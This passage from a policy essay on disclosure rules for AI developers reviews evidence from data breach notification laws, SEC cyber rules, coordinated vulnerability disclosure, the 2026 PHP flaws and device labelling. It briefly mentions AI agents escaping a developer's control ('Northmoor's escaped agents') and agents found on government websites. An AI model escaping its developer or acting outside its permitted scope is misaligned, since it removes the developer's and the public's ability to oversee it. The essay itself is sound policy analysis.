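The main answer to these harms is tiered disclosure, the division that Charnock and colleagues propose for internal models: a summary for the public and the detail for a regulator or auditor. Auditors in other industries already exchange sensitive documents through secure channels, and a promise of confidentiality can make a company more willing to let outsiders look. Some information could go to officials first and to the public after a short delay. One possible division for Northmoor, with a separate channel for other developers, would be:

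| Subject | Public | Regulator or auditor | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | A range, such as "25 to 50 people" | Exact number, roles and approval rules | Nothing |
| Staged thefts | How many testers tried and how many the monitors caught | How the successful ones worked | Methods that might work on them too |
| Software flaws | Share repaired on time | Full list of those still open | Flaws in shared software, at once |
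| Theft of weights | The fact of the theft, after urgent defensive work | Everything known, within days | Signs of the attack, at once |

The public column contains little that would help a thief, but publishing it would reveal far more than a typical framework does. The regulator's column contains the details that are most dangerous to publish and hardest for a layperson to interpret.

Tiering reduces public scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour public disclosure because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology. Transluce's discovery of OpenAI's agents on government websites is an example. If the important facts go only to officials, the public cannot tell whether officials understood them, ignored them or gave in to pressure. An office that holds every developer's list of weaknesses would also be a tempting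 target for the intelligence services that want the model weights.

Access to a confidential report also does not guarantee that the report is true. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can struggle to verify a report without access to the systems it describes. Outsiders can get that access, at least when companies agree to it. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks of using them.

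Tiered disclosure is still better than either publishing everything or trusting companies to choose what to publish. It needs a fixed minimum set of published figures, so that companies cannot reduce the public summary to vague claims. The regulator should also report on its own work, including how many reports it examined and how often it demanded changes. For most details, confidentiality should expire on a set date. A flaw that Northmoor repaired two years ago is of little use to a thief, but the public can still learn from its disclosure how long the company left it open and whether the regulator noticed.

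## Evidence from data breach notification laws and investor disclosure

American states have required companies to disclose breaches of personal data since 2003, so researchers have two decades of evidence on whether mandatory disclosure improves security. Since late 2023, federal rules have also required listed companies to report serious cyber incidents to investors and describe their security practices every year. These requirements, though not written with AI models in mind, resemble the two main duties in the state AI laws, which are to report incidents and to publish a framework.

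### Fifty states as a natural experiment

California enacted the first breach notification law in September 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. No other state had one until 2005. The rest followed over the next 13 years, ending with Alabama in 2018. For most of that period, some Americans were covered by a law and others were not. Researchers call this a natural experiment because they can compare states with and without a law, like the treated and untreated groups in an experiment.

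The comparison is fair only if states did not pass their laws in response to a trend in the outcome being studied. California's law meets this condition fairly well. Murciano-Goroff (2019) recounts in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* that hackers had broken into a state data centre holding information about officials, including legislators, and that the centre's managers said nothing for two months. The legislature then passed the bill with no votes against it, out of anger that had little to do with how well Californian companies were protecting their computers.

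Most studies of data breach notification laws use difference-in-differences. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* illustrates the method by comparing identity theft reports per 100,000 people in Colorado, which adopted a law, and New Mexico, which did not have one yet.

| State | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (new law) | 92.5 | 89.0 | −3.5 |
| New Mexico (no law) | 83.0 | 87.5 | +4.5 |

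The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

−3.5 − 4.5 = −8

If Colorado had followed New Mexico's path, its rate would have risen to 97. It was actually 89, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of about 8%. A simple before-and-after comparison for Colorado shows a fall of only 3.5, and comparing the two states in 2007 alone makes the law look harmful, because Colorado still had the higher rate.

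The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the states followed similar trends in earlier years. Comparing two states over two years proves very little, since a single fraud ring in New Mexico could produce the whole result. Actual studies pool dozens of states over many years. Staggered adoption also helps, because states' laws took effect in different years, while a recession or a new kind of fraud can hit the whole country at once.

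Spillover remains a problem even when states adopt laws at different times. A company with customers in 30 states may improve its security everywhere when the first few pass laws. When the next state passes one, the company has nothing left to change, so the new law appears to have no effect. Kesari suggests this is one reason later adopters may have gained less than early ones. Studies that compare states can therefore underestimate the laws' effect on the country as a whole.

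### Why breach counts mislead

Breach notification laws are hard to judge by counting reported breaches, because the laws themselves prompt many of the reports. The published count can rise while the actual number of breaches falls, as in the earlier example of Northmoor's escaped agents.

Difference-in-differences cannot remove this error because it subtracts only the changes that both groups of states share, and the law changes reporting mainly in the states that adopt it. Even a modest rise in reporting can hide an improvement. Suppose a law cuts breaches in one state from 100 a year to 80. If the share that became public rose from 30% to 37.5%, the public count would stay at 30 and the law would seem to have had no effect.

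Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, used difference-in-differences to study the laws that all 50 states and the District of Columbia had passed by 2018. They found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. They describe the result as a precise estimate of zero, which held across different periods and different kinds of companies, breaches and laws. They suggest that inconsistent standards and poor publicity may have made the laws ineffective.

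More reporting could have hidden a real fall in breaches, but only by offsetting it almost exactly in every one of those subgroups, which seems unlikely if the fall was large. Greenwood and Vaaler also found no lasting decrease in the misuse of data after breaches, a measure that depends less on what companies choose to announce. Their study is therefore good evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a small one.

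*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) used the same general method but reached the opposite conclusion. Companies had significantly fewer breaches after their states began requiring them to notify customers. The reduction was larger for companies that relied more on sensitive customer data or held more digital assets. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

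Kim and colleagues' finding is more persuasive because the count fell even though extra reporting should have raised it. The changes in staff and controls also offer a believable explanation. However, companies may have responded partly by looking less hard for breaches or counting fewer events as breaches, and either would lower the count just as better security would.

### Identity theft as the outcome

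Victims report identity theft themselves, so researchers can use it to study breach notification laws without relying on company reports. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used complaints collected by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average.

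The researchers reached that figure only after adding more years of data. With complaints up to 2006, they found a small decrease that could easily have been due to chance. *State Data Breach Notification Laws* (Schneier, 2009) reported a decrease of just 2% with data up to 2007. In *Recommended*, the blogger Dissent (2010) quotes Romanosky's explanation that the longer period included more observations and gave companies time to adapt. Romanosky added that the final result held up under many changes to the calculation. The explanation is reasonable, but a result that tripled with two more years of data could change again.

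The size of the effect is a little surprising, because Romanosky and colleagues attribute no more than 35% of known identity theft cases to corporate breaches. If the laws reduced only the cases due to breaches, those cases would have to fall by at least 17% to produce a 6.1% fall in all identity theft. Consumers who receive a warning may also protect themselves against other fraud, which would make the 6.1% figure more plausible.

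Kesari used the same FTC complaint data, up to 2020, with a different method called synthetic control. He compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted average of states without one, choosing the weights so that the average matched the state's identity theft rates before the law. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the law takes effect. This method avoids having to find a single state that follows the same trend. Kesari estimated that the basic laws reduced identity theft rates by 5.6%, similar to what Romanosky and colleagues found.

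Kesari's main contribution is to analyze the laws' provisions separately. The table shows the estimated change in identity theft reports after states adopted each provision.

| Provision | Change in reports |
|---|---|
| The company must notify people if a thief takes encrypted data together with the key | −11.5% |
| The company must tell a state regulator, usually the attorney general | −9.6% |
| The law sets a deadline for telling consumers | −9.3% |
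| The company must tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| The basic duty to tell the people affected | −5.6% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| The company must notify people even if it judges the risk of harm to be low | +4.9% |

Laws that require companies to notify regulators and credit agencies are associated with larger reductions in identity theft than laws that require them to notify only consumers. This is plausible because regulators can investigate the company and credit agencies can watch for fraud, while many consumers throw the letter away. Kesari cites estimates that 9% to 30% of people accept the free credit freezes or identity protection that companies offer after a breach. A notification deadline may help because a warning is of little use after a thief has opened an account.

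The encryption rule closes a loophole. Most states excuse a company from notifying anyone if the stolen data was encrypted, but some of those laws did not cover cases where the thief also takes the key. When California's legislators addressed this, they expected the main benefit to come from companies encrypting more data and guarding it properly, rather than from more notices to consumers. When an exemption is specific, companies know exactly what to do to avoid an embarrassing disclosure.

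The strangest result is in the last row, where states that made companies announce even breaches they considered harmless saw more identity theft reports. Kesari attributes this to the exemption for harmless breaches in other states. Companies there usually have to investigate a breach before they can claim the exemption, and this work, or the hope of avoiding disclosure, improves their security. The extra letters may instead have made people report more identity theft without any more of it happening, though Kesari sees little evidence for this. Thaw's *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* offers a sensible compromise, in which a law can exempt harmless breaches but the company must notify unless it can show that the exemption applies.

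The table is more useful for forming hypotheses about which provisions work than for drafting laws. It gives no margins of error, so the difference between 9.3% and 11.5% may be due to chance. Effects also varied considerably from state to state, and states may have adopted several provisions around the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, with data up to 2015, also found that notifying regulators and credit agencies helped, but its results on deadlines, encryption and the exemption for harmless breaches were the opposite of Kesari's.

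### What companies did differently

Murciano-Goroff looked at whether companies updated their software, rather than relying on reports. When a browser opens a website, the web server often sends the version number of the software it is running. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had stored this information for years. Murciano-Goroff used it to work out the age of the server software at 213,810 American companies between 2000 and 2018.

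The test of California's law used only data up to 2005 and companies with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, grocers and nursing homes. A nursing home in Ohio had no reason to care about a Californian law, so it could be compared with one in Los Angeles. The study focused on Apache, then the most popular server program, because its users had to install updates themselves and each server's announcement showed the exact version it was running.

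Californian companies ran software about ten days newer than it would otherwise have been, an improvement of 1.7% at a time when the average age was more than 19 months. Some companies hid their version numbers, and different assumptions about the hidden versions raise the estimate to as much as 2.7%. Users of Microsoft's server software showed no significant change, but the records for that software included only major versions and would have missed small updates.

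An improvement of that size would prevent very few break-ins. In a separate part of the study, companies whose software was twice as old had about 12% higher odds of a publicly known hack. If the software's age caused that difference, software 1.7% newer would reduce the odds by about 0.3%. Companies may have made bigger changes elsewhere, such as encrypting data or training staff, but this is the most direct comparison available of a security habit before and after a law.

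Murciano-Goroff also reports that companies with more than 250 employees responded more strongly, with software around 8% newer. The printed estimates do not support this. The estimated effect is 0.49 months for smaller companies and 1.53 months for larger ones, but only 0.33 months for all companies together. An average cannot be smaller than both of its parts, so there is probably an error, and the result for large firms is not reliable enough to use.

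Ashraf and Sunder (2023) found in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* that after states passed breach laws, companies were more likely to increase their security investment and to have a cybersecurity officer. Their cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand for the risk of owning the company, fell. This effect was weaker for companies that already managed their cyber risk, as one would expect if the laws worked by changing what managers did. Share prices also rose on key dates in the passage of the laws, which suggests that investors expected the benefits to exceed the costs.

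### Whether customers leave

In theory, companies improve their security because they fear losing customers after a disclosure. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this with the Home Depot breach, one of the largest retail breaches on record. In September 2014, a journalist revealed that criminals had been stealing card details from the company, the biggest American home improvement chain. Home Depot estimated that the criminals took 56 million card numbers.

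A bank gave the researchers its record of debit card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. Because the breach affected every store, the researchers compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, within three miles with the 114 that did not. Customers could switch more easily where a Lowe's was close, so if they wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen further at those stores.

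The estimated effects on sales and the number of visits were both approximately zero. Hydari and colleagues conclude that breach notification laws may be ineffective because their main mechanism is missing.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The margin of error on sales includes a loss of about 16%. The figures for visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The design would also miss customers who put off buying a new kitchen, if they did so equally in both groups. People may also respond differently to a breach at a shop that sells timber than to one at a bank or a software supplier. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of another retailer whose customers spent less through the sales channel that hackers had breached, though many moved to the retailer's other channel and the effect faded.

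Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that customers will leave a company after a breach. In the earlier example, Northmoor doubled its security spending because it expected a disclosed theft to cost it $500 million in business. If customers stayed, as Home Depot's seem to have done, that extra incentive would disappear. Companies would still have to pay for lawyers, repairs and compensation, and those costs may explain why Ashraf and Sunder found that managers responded anyway.

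### Why the studies disagree and which to believe

The studies measure different things, and the law can distort some of those measures by changing what people report.

| Study | Outcome | Result | Can the law itself distort the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and Vaaler | Breaches and later misuse of data | No decrease | Yes, especially the breach counts |
| Kim and colleagues | Breaches at each company | Significant decrease | Yes |
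| Romanosky and colleagues | Identity theft | 6.1% decrease | Somewhat, if letters prompt victims to complain |
| Kesari | Identity theft | 5.6% decrease for a basic law | Somewhat, for the same reason |
| Murciano-Goroff | Age of server software | 1.7% to 2.7% newer | Hardly |
| Ashraf and Sunder | Security investment and cost of equity | More investment, lower cost | Hardly, for the cost of equity |
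| Hydari and colleagues | Sales after one disclosure | No detectable loss | No |

Some of these findings only seem to conflict. A law could make companies update their servers slightly sooner and reduce identity theft by a few per cent without changing the number of published breaches. Identity theft can fall without any improvement in security if people who receive a breach notice freeze their credit in time.

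The period studied also matters. Murciano-Goroff studied the first law in its first years, when companies had the most to change and had had the least time to do it. Romanosky and colleagues found a larger effect as their data grew, while Kesari's figures for late adopters include increases in Texas and Florida. The laws also differ, so a study that treats all fifty as the same may average strong provisions with weak ones.

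But method explains part of the conflict, and that part is harder to dismiss. According to Kesari, Greenwood and Vaaler also examined identity theft reports and found no effect, although Kesari and Romanosky's team both found a decrease of about 6%. The two estimates of a decrease don't independently confirm each other, because they come from the same FTC database. Its coverage is uneven, since many victims never complain and only about half of the states' attorneys general and consumer agencies contribute reports.

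The evidence on what companies did deserves the most weight. Murciano-Goroff's server records, which do not depend on anyone's willingness to report, show a real but very small change. Ashraf and Sunder's findings are in the same direction. The identity theft studies deserve less weight, and make a reduction of a few per cent plausible without proving it. Published breach counts deserve the least weight, whether as evidence that the laws work or that they don't. Together, the studies suggest that breach laws have improved security modestly, but do not support the hope that disclosure alone will transform it.

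### What the SEC's rules require

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted its cybersecurity rules in July 2023. The rules require public companies to make two kinds of disclosure and place similar duties on foreign ones.

The first is an incident report, which a company files publicly under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The report is due within four business days of the company deciding that an incident is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the US attorney general can allow it to delay the filing to protect national security or public safety.

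The second is a statement on practices in Item 1C of the annual report. The company must describe how it identifies and manages cyber risks, how its board oversees them, and what expertise its managers have.

*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, by Haapamäki and Sihvonen, quotes AT&T filings that show how much more investors can learn from an incident report than from an annual description of security. In its annual report of February 2024, the company wrote that its audit committee reviewed security and that it had "a large team of highly trained security professionals", a description that would have fitted almost any large company. In July it reported that intruders had copied records of customers' calls and texts from an outside cloud service between 14 and 25 April. AT&T had learned of the theft on 19 April, and the Justice Department had twice allowed it to delay the announcement.

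### What companies wrote about their practices

Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined the first yearly statements of 3,440 companies, all filed in 2024. The statements averaged 739 words. Summaries of each one by a language model were on average 59% shorter, a rough sign of how much was padding. Only about one word in 20 was a concrete detail such as a name, a number or a date.

The rule produced new information. Before it, the typical company's annual report had about 25 sentences on cybersecurity, most of them general warnings that an attack could do harm. Companies kept those sentences and added 29 more, mainly about procedures, the board and management.

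The companies' statements had surprisingly little to do with their security. Companies that had suffered a cyberattack did not write longer or more specific statements than others, and neither did those with known weaknesses in their IT controls. Company size was a much better predictor. The largest companies wrote about 900 words and the smallest about 500. Companies' statements also tended to resemble those of their competitors, and companies whose annual reports contained more legal language wrote less and gave fewer details.

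Readers cannot tell whether a vague statement reflects caution or weak security, and investors seem to have paid the statements little attention. Haapamäki and Sihvonen compared the statements with three-day movements in share price and trading volume for 1,204 companies whose annual reports did not coincide with earnings news. Longer or more specific statements were not associated with larger movements in either, even among companies in high-risk industries or those with a previous incident. After the rule took effect, analysts did not ask noticeably more about cybersecurity in calls with managers, compared with analysts who followed foreign companies the rule did not cover.

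The study covers only one year, and an annual report contains so much else that a small reaction to the statements would be hard to see. The researchers tried to isolate the statements by looking at companies that had forgotten to include one and added it later, but they found only 11 such companies. Investors may also learn to use the statements once they can compare several years of them.

The rule's benefits may be internal to companies. Experts the researchers interviewed thought its main value was in making companies document their procedures. Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent* adds that cyber risks became more visible to senior management. These changes could improve security even if investors ignore the disclosures, though neither the interviews nor the filings show that they have.

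### How markets reacted to incidents

Bell (2026), in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, found that companies disclosed breaches far more quickly after the SEC's rule, because more of them used the 8-K form. Investors reacted more strongly to 8-K reports than to other breach announcements, even after Bell allowed for how serious the incidents were. But the first reports became shorter and less specific. Companies also became more likely to file a second report, which may have supplied some of the missing detail.

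SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures* reports a modest fall in share price, typically about 0.7% after one day and 2.1% after five. For a company worth $100 billion, a 2.1% fall is a loss of $2.1 billion, which is enough to concern its directors. Investors responded in a way that Home Depot's customers did not.

The weak point of the reporting duty is that companies decide for themselves whether an incident is material. By 21 May 2026, almost two and a half years after the duty began, only 29 companies had filed a report under the compulsory heading, according to compliancehub.wiki (2026), which cites a count by the law firm Debevoise. Another 50 had voluntarily reported incidents under a different heading, either before deciding whether the incident was material or after deciding that it was not. Most of the voluntary reports never led to a decision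 that the incident was material.

These numbers may mean that companies are telling investors about more than the law requires, which would be a success, or that they are using the voluntary heading to avoid admitting that an incident is serious. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes companies' incentive to adjust the facts of an incident to postpone disclosure, since an early announcement can attract further attacks before they have repaired the damage.

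### Pressure to repeal the rules

The rules were still in force in early December 2026, but they face opposition. In January, the SEC began a general review of Regulation S-K, which contains the duty to describe security practices. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) says the review aims to remove requirements that burden companies without meaningfully benefiting investors. In April, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal both cybersecurity duties or narrow them considerably. They argued that the yearly statement gives one risk too much prominence, according to freewritings.law (2026). SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same changes for foreign companies. The SEC had already received a separate petition to abolish the incident reports.

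The research supports the associations on one of the two duties, the yearly statements on security practices. Haapamäki and Sihvonen found no sign that investors use these statements, which companies must pay to prepare. Bell's evidence contradicts the associations on incident reports, which reach the market sooner and provide more information than the alternatives do. A regulator that wanted to cut costs and keep what works would start by cutting the yearly statements.

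### Incidents compared with practices

Both bodies of evidence favour disclosing incidents over describing practices in general terms. An incident report describes a specific, dated event that people can respond to, whereas a general description of practices is usually true of good and bad companies alike. Incident disclosure laws can also change companies' practices without requiring companies to describe them. The companies Ashraf and Sunder studied invested more in security after breach notification laws passed, although the laws only required them to disclose breaches.

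This is a problem for the state AI laws, which rely mostly on the weaker of the two tools. California's S.B. 53 lets a developer describe its approach to securing model weights in its own words, much as the SEC lets a company describe its risk management. Northmoor's one-sentence entry would fit in a typical Item 1C disclosure. The incident rules in California, New York and Illinois cover a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. If a breach law had the same condition, a company could lose 56 million card numbers without having to report it.

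Disclosing practices may still be useful despite this comparison. The SEC requires companies to describe their practices in prose, and nobody has tested the effect of requiring comparable figures, such as the share of staged thefts that a company's monitors caught. A regulator that can order improvements might also make good use of a description that investors ignore.

AI laws are also unlikely to achieve everything that breach laws did. Part of the fall in identity theft probably came from consumers and credit agencies acting on a warning, but nobody can freeze a stolen model the way a bank freezes an account. Officials and other developers could still act on an early report. Kesari estimates larger reductions in identity theft for laws that set a deadline and require companies to tell a regulator, which modestly supports sending reports to them first.

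The SEC's materiality test would be a poor substitute for an AI incident rule because it depends on whether an event matters to the company's investors, not whether it endangers anyone else. It also doesn't apply to companies without publicly traded securities. A rule for AI should require a report whenever someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, as the FRONTIER Act would, so that the developer doesn't have to judge the incident's importance before the deadline begins.

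## Evidence from software and connected devices

Breach notices come after the damage, whereas software researchers often disclose a weakness before any criminal has used it. More recently, governments have required makers of software and connected devices to disclose how they build and support their products.

### How a publication deadline works

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software tells the company privately, the company writes a patch, and the details become public once customers can install it. If the researcher published the flaw immediately, attackers would learn of it at the same time as customers. Many researchers set a deadline and publish on that date whether or not a patch exists, because a company could otherwise delay publication by putting off the patch.

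Suppose someone discovers on 1 March that a crafted web address opens Northmoor's customer accounts without a password. Under a 90-day disclosure deadline, Northmoor has until 30 May to fix the flaw. If it misses that date, the details are published, and anyone can learn how to get into the accounts and how long Northmoor knew. Without a deadline, delay does the company little harm, because its customers don't know about the flaw.

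In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) measured how publishing a flaw affects the speed of patching, using records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, a centre that passes researchers' reports to software makers. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch an unpatched flaw at any given moment, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Besides the pressure of disclosure, CERT/CC's involvement also mattered. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws it had not handled, perhaps for lack of its contacts and analysis.

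The data are old, covering 2001 to 2003, according to Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). No one chose at random which flaws to publish, so the published and secret flaws may have differed in ways the researchers could not see.

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has a longer and more recent record. Its researchers had used coordinated disclosure without a deadline for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. In figures last updated in July 2025, Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when it began allowing up to 14 days' grace after its 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The other 60 became public without a patch. The team's headline rate of 96.9% counts the 238 late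 fixes as on time.

The most recent fixes have been slower. Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025* lists 37 flaws that the team reported from June 2025 and vendors had fixed by mid-March 2026. Vendors fixed 25 of them, about two thirds, within 90 days. The three slowest fixes took about 200 days and were for a component of Google's own Pixel phones. The sample is small, so a few difficult repairs could account for the slowdown.

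Project Zero is judging its own policy and has no comparison group. It also deals mostly with rich companies, with 64% of the flaws it submitted under the deadline from 2019 to 2021 going to Microsoft, Apple and Google (Schoen, 2022). Still, the evidence that publication speeds up repairs is firmer than most of the evidence on breach laws, because researchers know when they reported a flaw and when the patch came out, but nobody knows how many breaches companies failed to notice.

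### Whether publication helps attackers

Publishing flaws to get faster patches is not worthwhile if it also causes more attacks. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers, because a typical report describes only one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine. Anyone skilled enough to find the others could usually have carried out the attack without the report, and a patch tends to arrive soon after the vendor misses the deadline.

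However, research by the security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute found a strong relationship between the release of exploit code (programs that carry out an attack) and real attacks. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* notes that published code also helps antivirus companies recognise attacks, so better detection may explain part of this relationship. Bellis, in *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap*, puts the attackers' head start at 47 days when an exploit appears before the patch, but calls such cases rare. Bellis works for Kenna, which had a commercial interest in the subject.

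These findings are compatible, because a description of a flaw helps an attacker much less than a working exploit does. They support publishing the description on time and withholding the exploit until customers can protect themselves.

Keeping a flaw secret also carries risks, because attackers may already know about it. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted the flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed, and found 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. CERT/CC warns researchers and vendors that the publication date they agree on does not bind adversaries.

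### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Project Zero's argument depends on exploits being hard to develop. AI models have made developing them easier, and two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, show what can happen as a result.

A PHP developer saw the first signs of the worse flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every possible fix risked breaking something else. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which funds some of PHP's developers, calls the delay a structural failure. Because the flaw was found internally, no outside researcher was waiting to publish it.

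On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way to use the flaw in PHP to take over servers. Its researchers had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Pearlman, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz reported it on 24 August. The patch changed about 200 files. PHP's developers gave it privately to the largest web hosts first, to protect much of the web before attackers could study it.

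Information about the flaws began to leak two days before the planned release. Their catalogue numbers spread online, Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and another company shipped software containing the fix. The public patches came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

Amazon detected an exploitation attempt four days before disclosure, according to Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the release, but most of it failed. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), by the security company GreyNoise, records 209,276 attempts against the company's monitoring servers by 28 October. GreyNoise could confirm two successes, both from one address. There were few real victims, but some attacks were serious.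 Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports one that compromised 24 firewalls and reached targets in four countries.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, says coordinated disclosure helped to avert mass break-ins, but so did luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The early attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The second possibility is more worrying for disclosure policy, because secrecy doesn't protect anyone for long when several parties can find the same flaw independently. Three teams of defenders found the same problem within two weeks, so it would not be surprising if an attacker did too.

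AI has helped defenders as well, but unevenly. Google uses one AI agent to write several candidate patches for Chrome, another to choose between them and a third to write tests, before a person reviews the result (Security Affairs, *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*). PHP relies on a small group of volunteers and contractors, according to Daubois (2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Between July and mid-October they published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, repeated or impossible to reproduce. In November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which remained because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Moussouris (2026, *PHP2Shell*) expects many more disclosures of this kind, with many parties to coordinate, as researchers use AI to examine the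 same basic software.

Finding flaws has become easy for both attackers and defenders, so the advantage now goes to whoever can exploit or repair them fastest.

### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero responded in November 2026 by tightening its disclosure rule. The team now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team also dropped the extra 30 days it used to give customers to install a patch, because attackers using AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

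Few vendors would meet the new deadlines at their recent pace. Of the 37 fixes in the 2025 list, ten took 60 days or less, and three of those took 30 or less. PHP's fix would have missed both deadlines. Under a strict 30-day rule, details of the flaw would have come out on 10 September, nearly six weeks before the fix. However, Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions where publication could cause very widespread harm, and the team has granted five in 12 years.

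Vendors told the team that short deadlines might make them fix a publicised flaw before a worse one, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. These fears are reasonable, but past repair times partly reflect the old deadline, since a company with 90 days has little reason to finish in 30. Lowering the limit in stages will show which companies can go faster. Lowering it looks much less fair to unpaid maintainers, who also face 30-day limits (Shepherd, 2026, *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*).

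The team made another change that lawmakers could copy. It used to exchange several messages with a vendor over whether a flaw counted as fixed. It will still track repairs, but it now publishes on a set date whether or not the flaw counts as fixed.

### Britain's rules for connected devices

Researchers' deadlines are a custom without legal force, but Britain turned part of the custom into law with the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Its security rules took effect in April 2024 and cover consumer devices that connect to a network, such as doorbells, televisions and baby monitors. Manufacturers may not give their devices a shared default password. They must publish a contact for reporting flaws, say when people who report them can expect a reply, and state the date until which they will supply security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide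 revenue, whichever is higher.

An official can check much of this by examining a shop-bought device and the maker's website. The Act sets no minimum support period, so a maker could lawfully promise only one year. But if a maker promises "updates until 31 March 2028", customers can compare that date with a rival's and later hold the maker to it.

Yearly surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that the share of device makers with a public policy for receiving reports of flaws rose from about 10% in 2018 to 27% in 2022, before the duty applied. Some of these makers were probably preparing for it, because the government had published a voluntary code with similar requirements in 2018 and then said it would legislate. Any increase after April 2024 can therefore be attributed to the Act only if it exceeds the earlier trend. The figures also support a legal duty, since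 nearly three quarters of makers still had no policy after four years of encouragement.

The number of companies with vulnerability disclosure policies measures compliance but doesn't show whether products are safer. A company could publish an address for reporting vulnerabilities and never read the messages, although a researcher who got no reply would soon find out.

### Labels and what people buy

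Singapore has graded the security of connected devices on four levels since 2020. The first level requires the maker to declare that the device meets basic requirements, including having no shared default passwords. The second adds secure development practices. The third requires a laboratory to analyse the software, and the fourth requires it to try to break into the device as well. The scheme is voluntary for most products, but home Wi-Fi routers must carry a label.

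Labels depend on shoppers noticing them. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021), in *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?*, showed label information to 1,371 people in the United States. Participants generally understood which details signalled more risk, but they were not always more willing to buy a safer device, sometimes because the safer feature seemed inconvenient. Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, asked people to choose between imaginary devices with different labels, features and prices. Participants preferred a labelled device to an unlabelled one, unless the label implied poor security, and would generally pay as much for security as for extra functions.

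That last result suggests that labels showing bad grades would have to be compulsory, because no maker would volunteer a label that put buyers off. However, both experiments measured only what people said they would choose. Home Depot's customers kept shopping there after its breach, even though they had a real reason to worry about security. The rule for routers is more dependable because it keeps unlabelled routers out of shops, whatever buyers think.

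### Attestations and ingredient lists

After hackers reached US government networks through software from the company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered agencies in May 2021 to buy more secure software. Two kinds of disclosure followed. The first was a form on which software producers attest that they follow practices drawn from NIST guidance, such as separating the environments where they build software. The deadlines for collecting these forms did not arrive until 2024. The second was the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program. In 2021, the telecommunications agency NTIA set its minimum contents, including each component's name, supplier and version. Agencies could ask for this list but did not have to.

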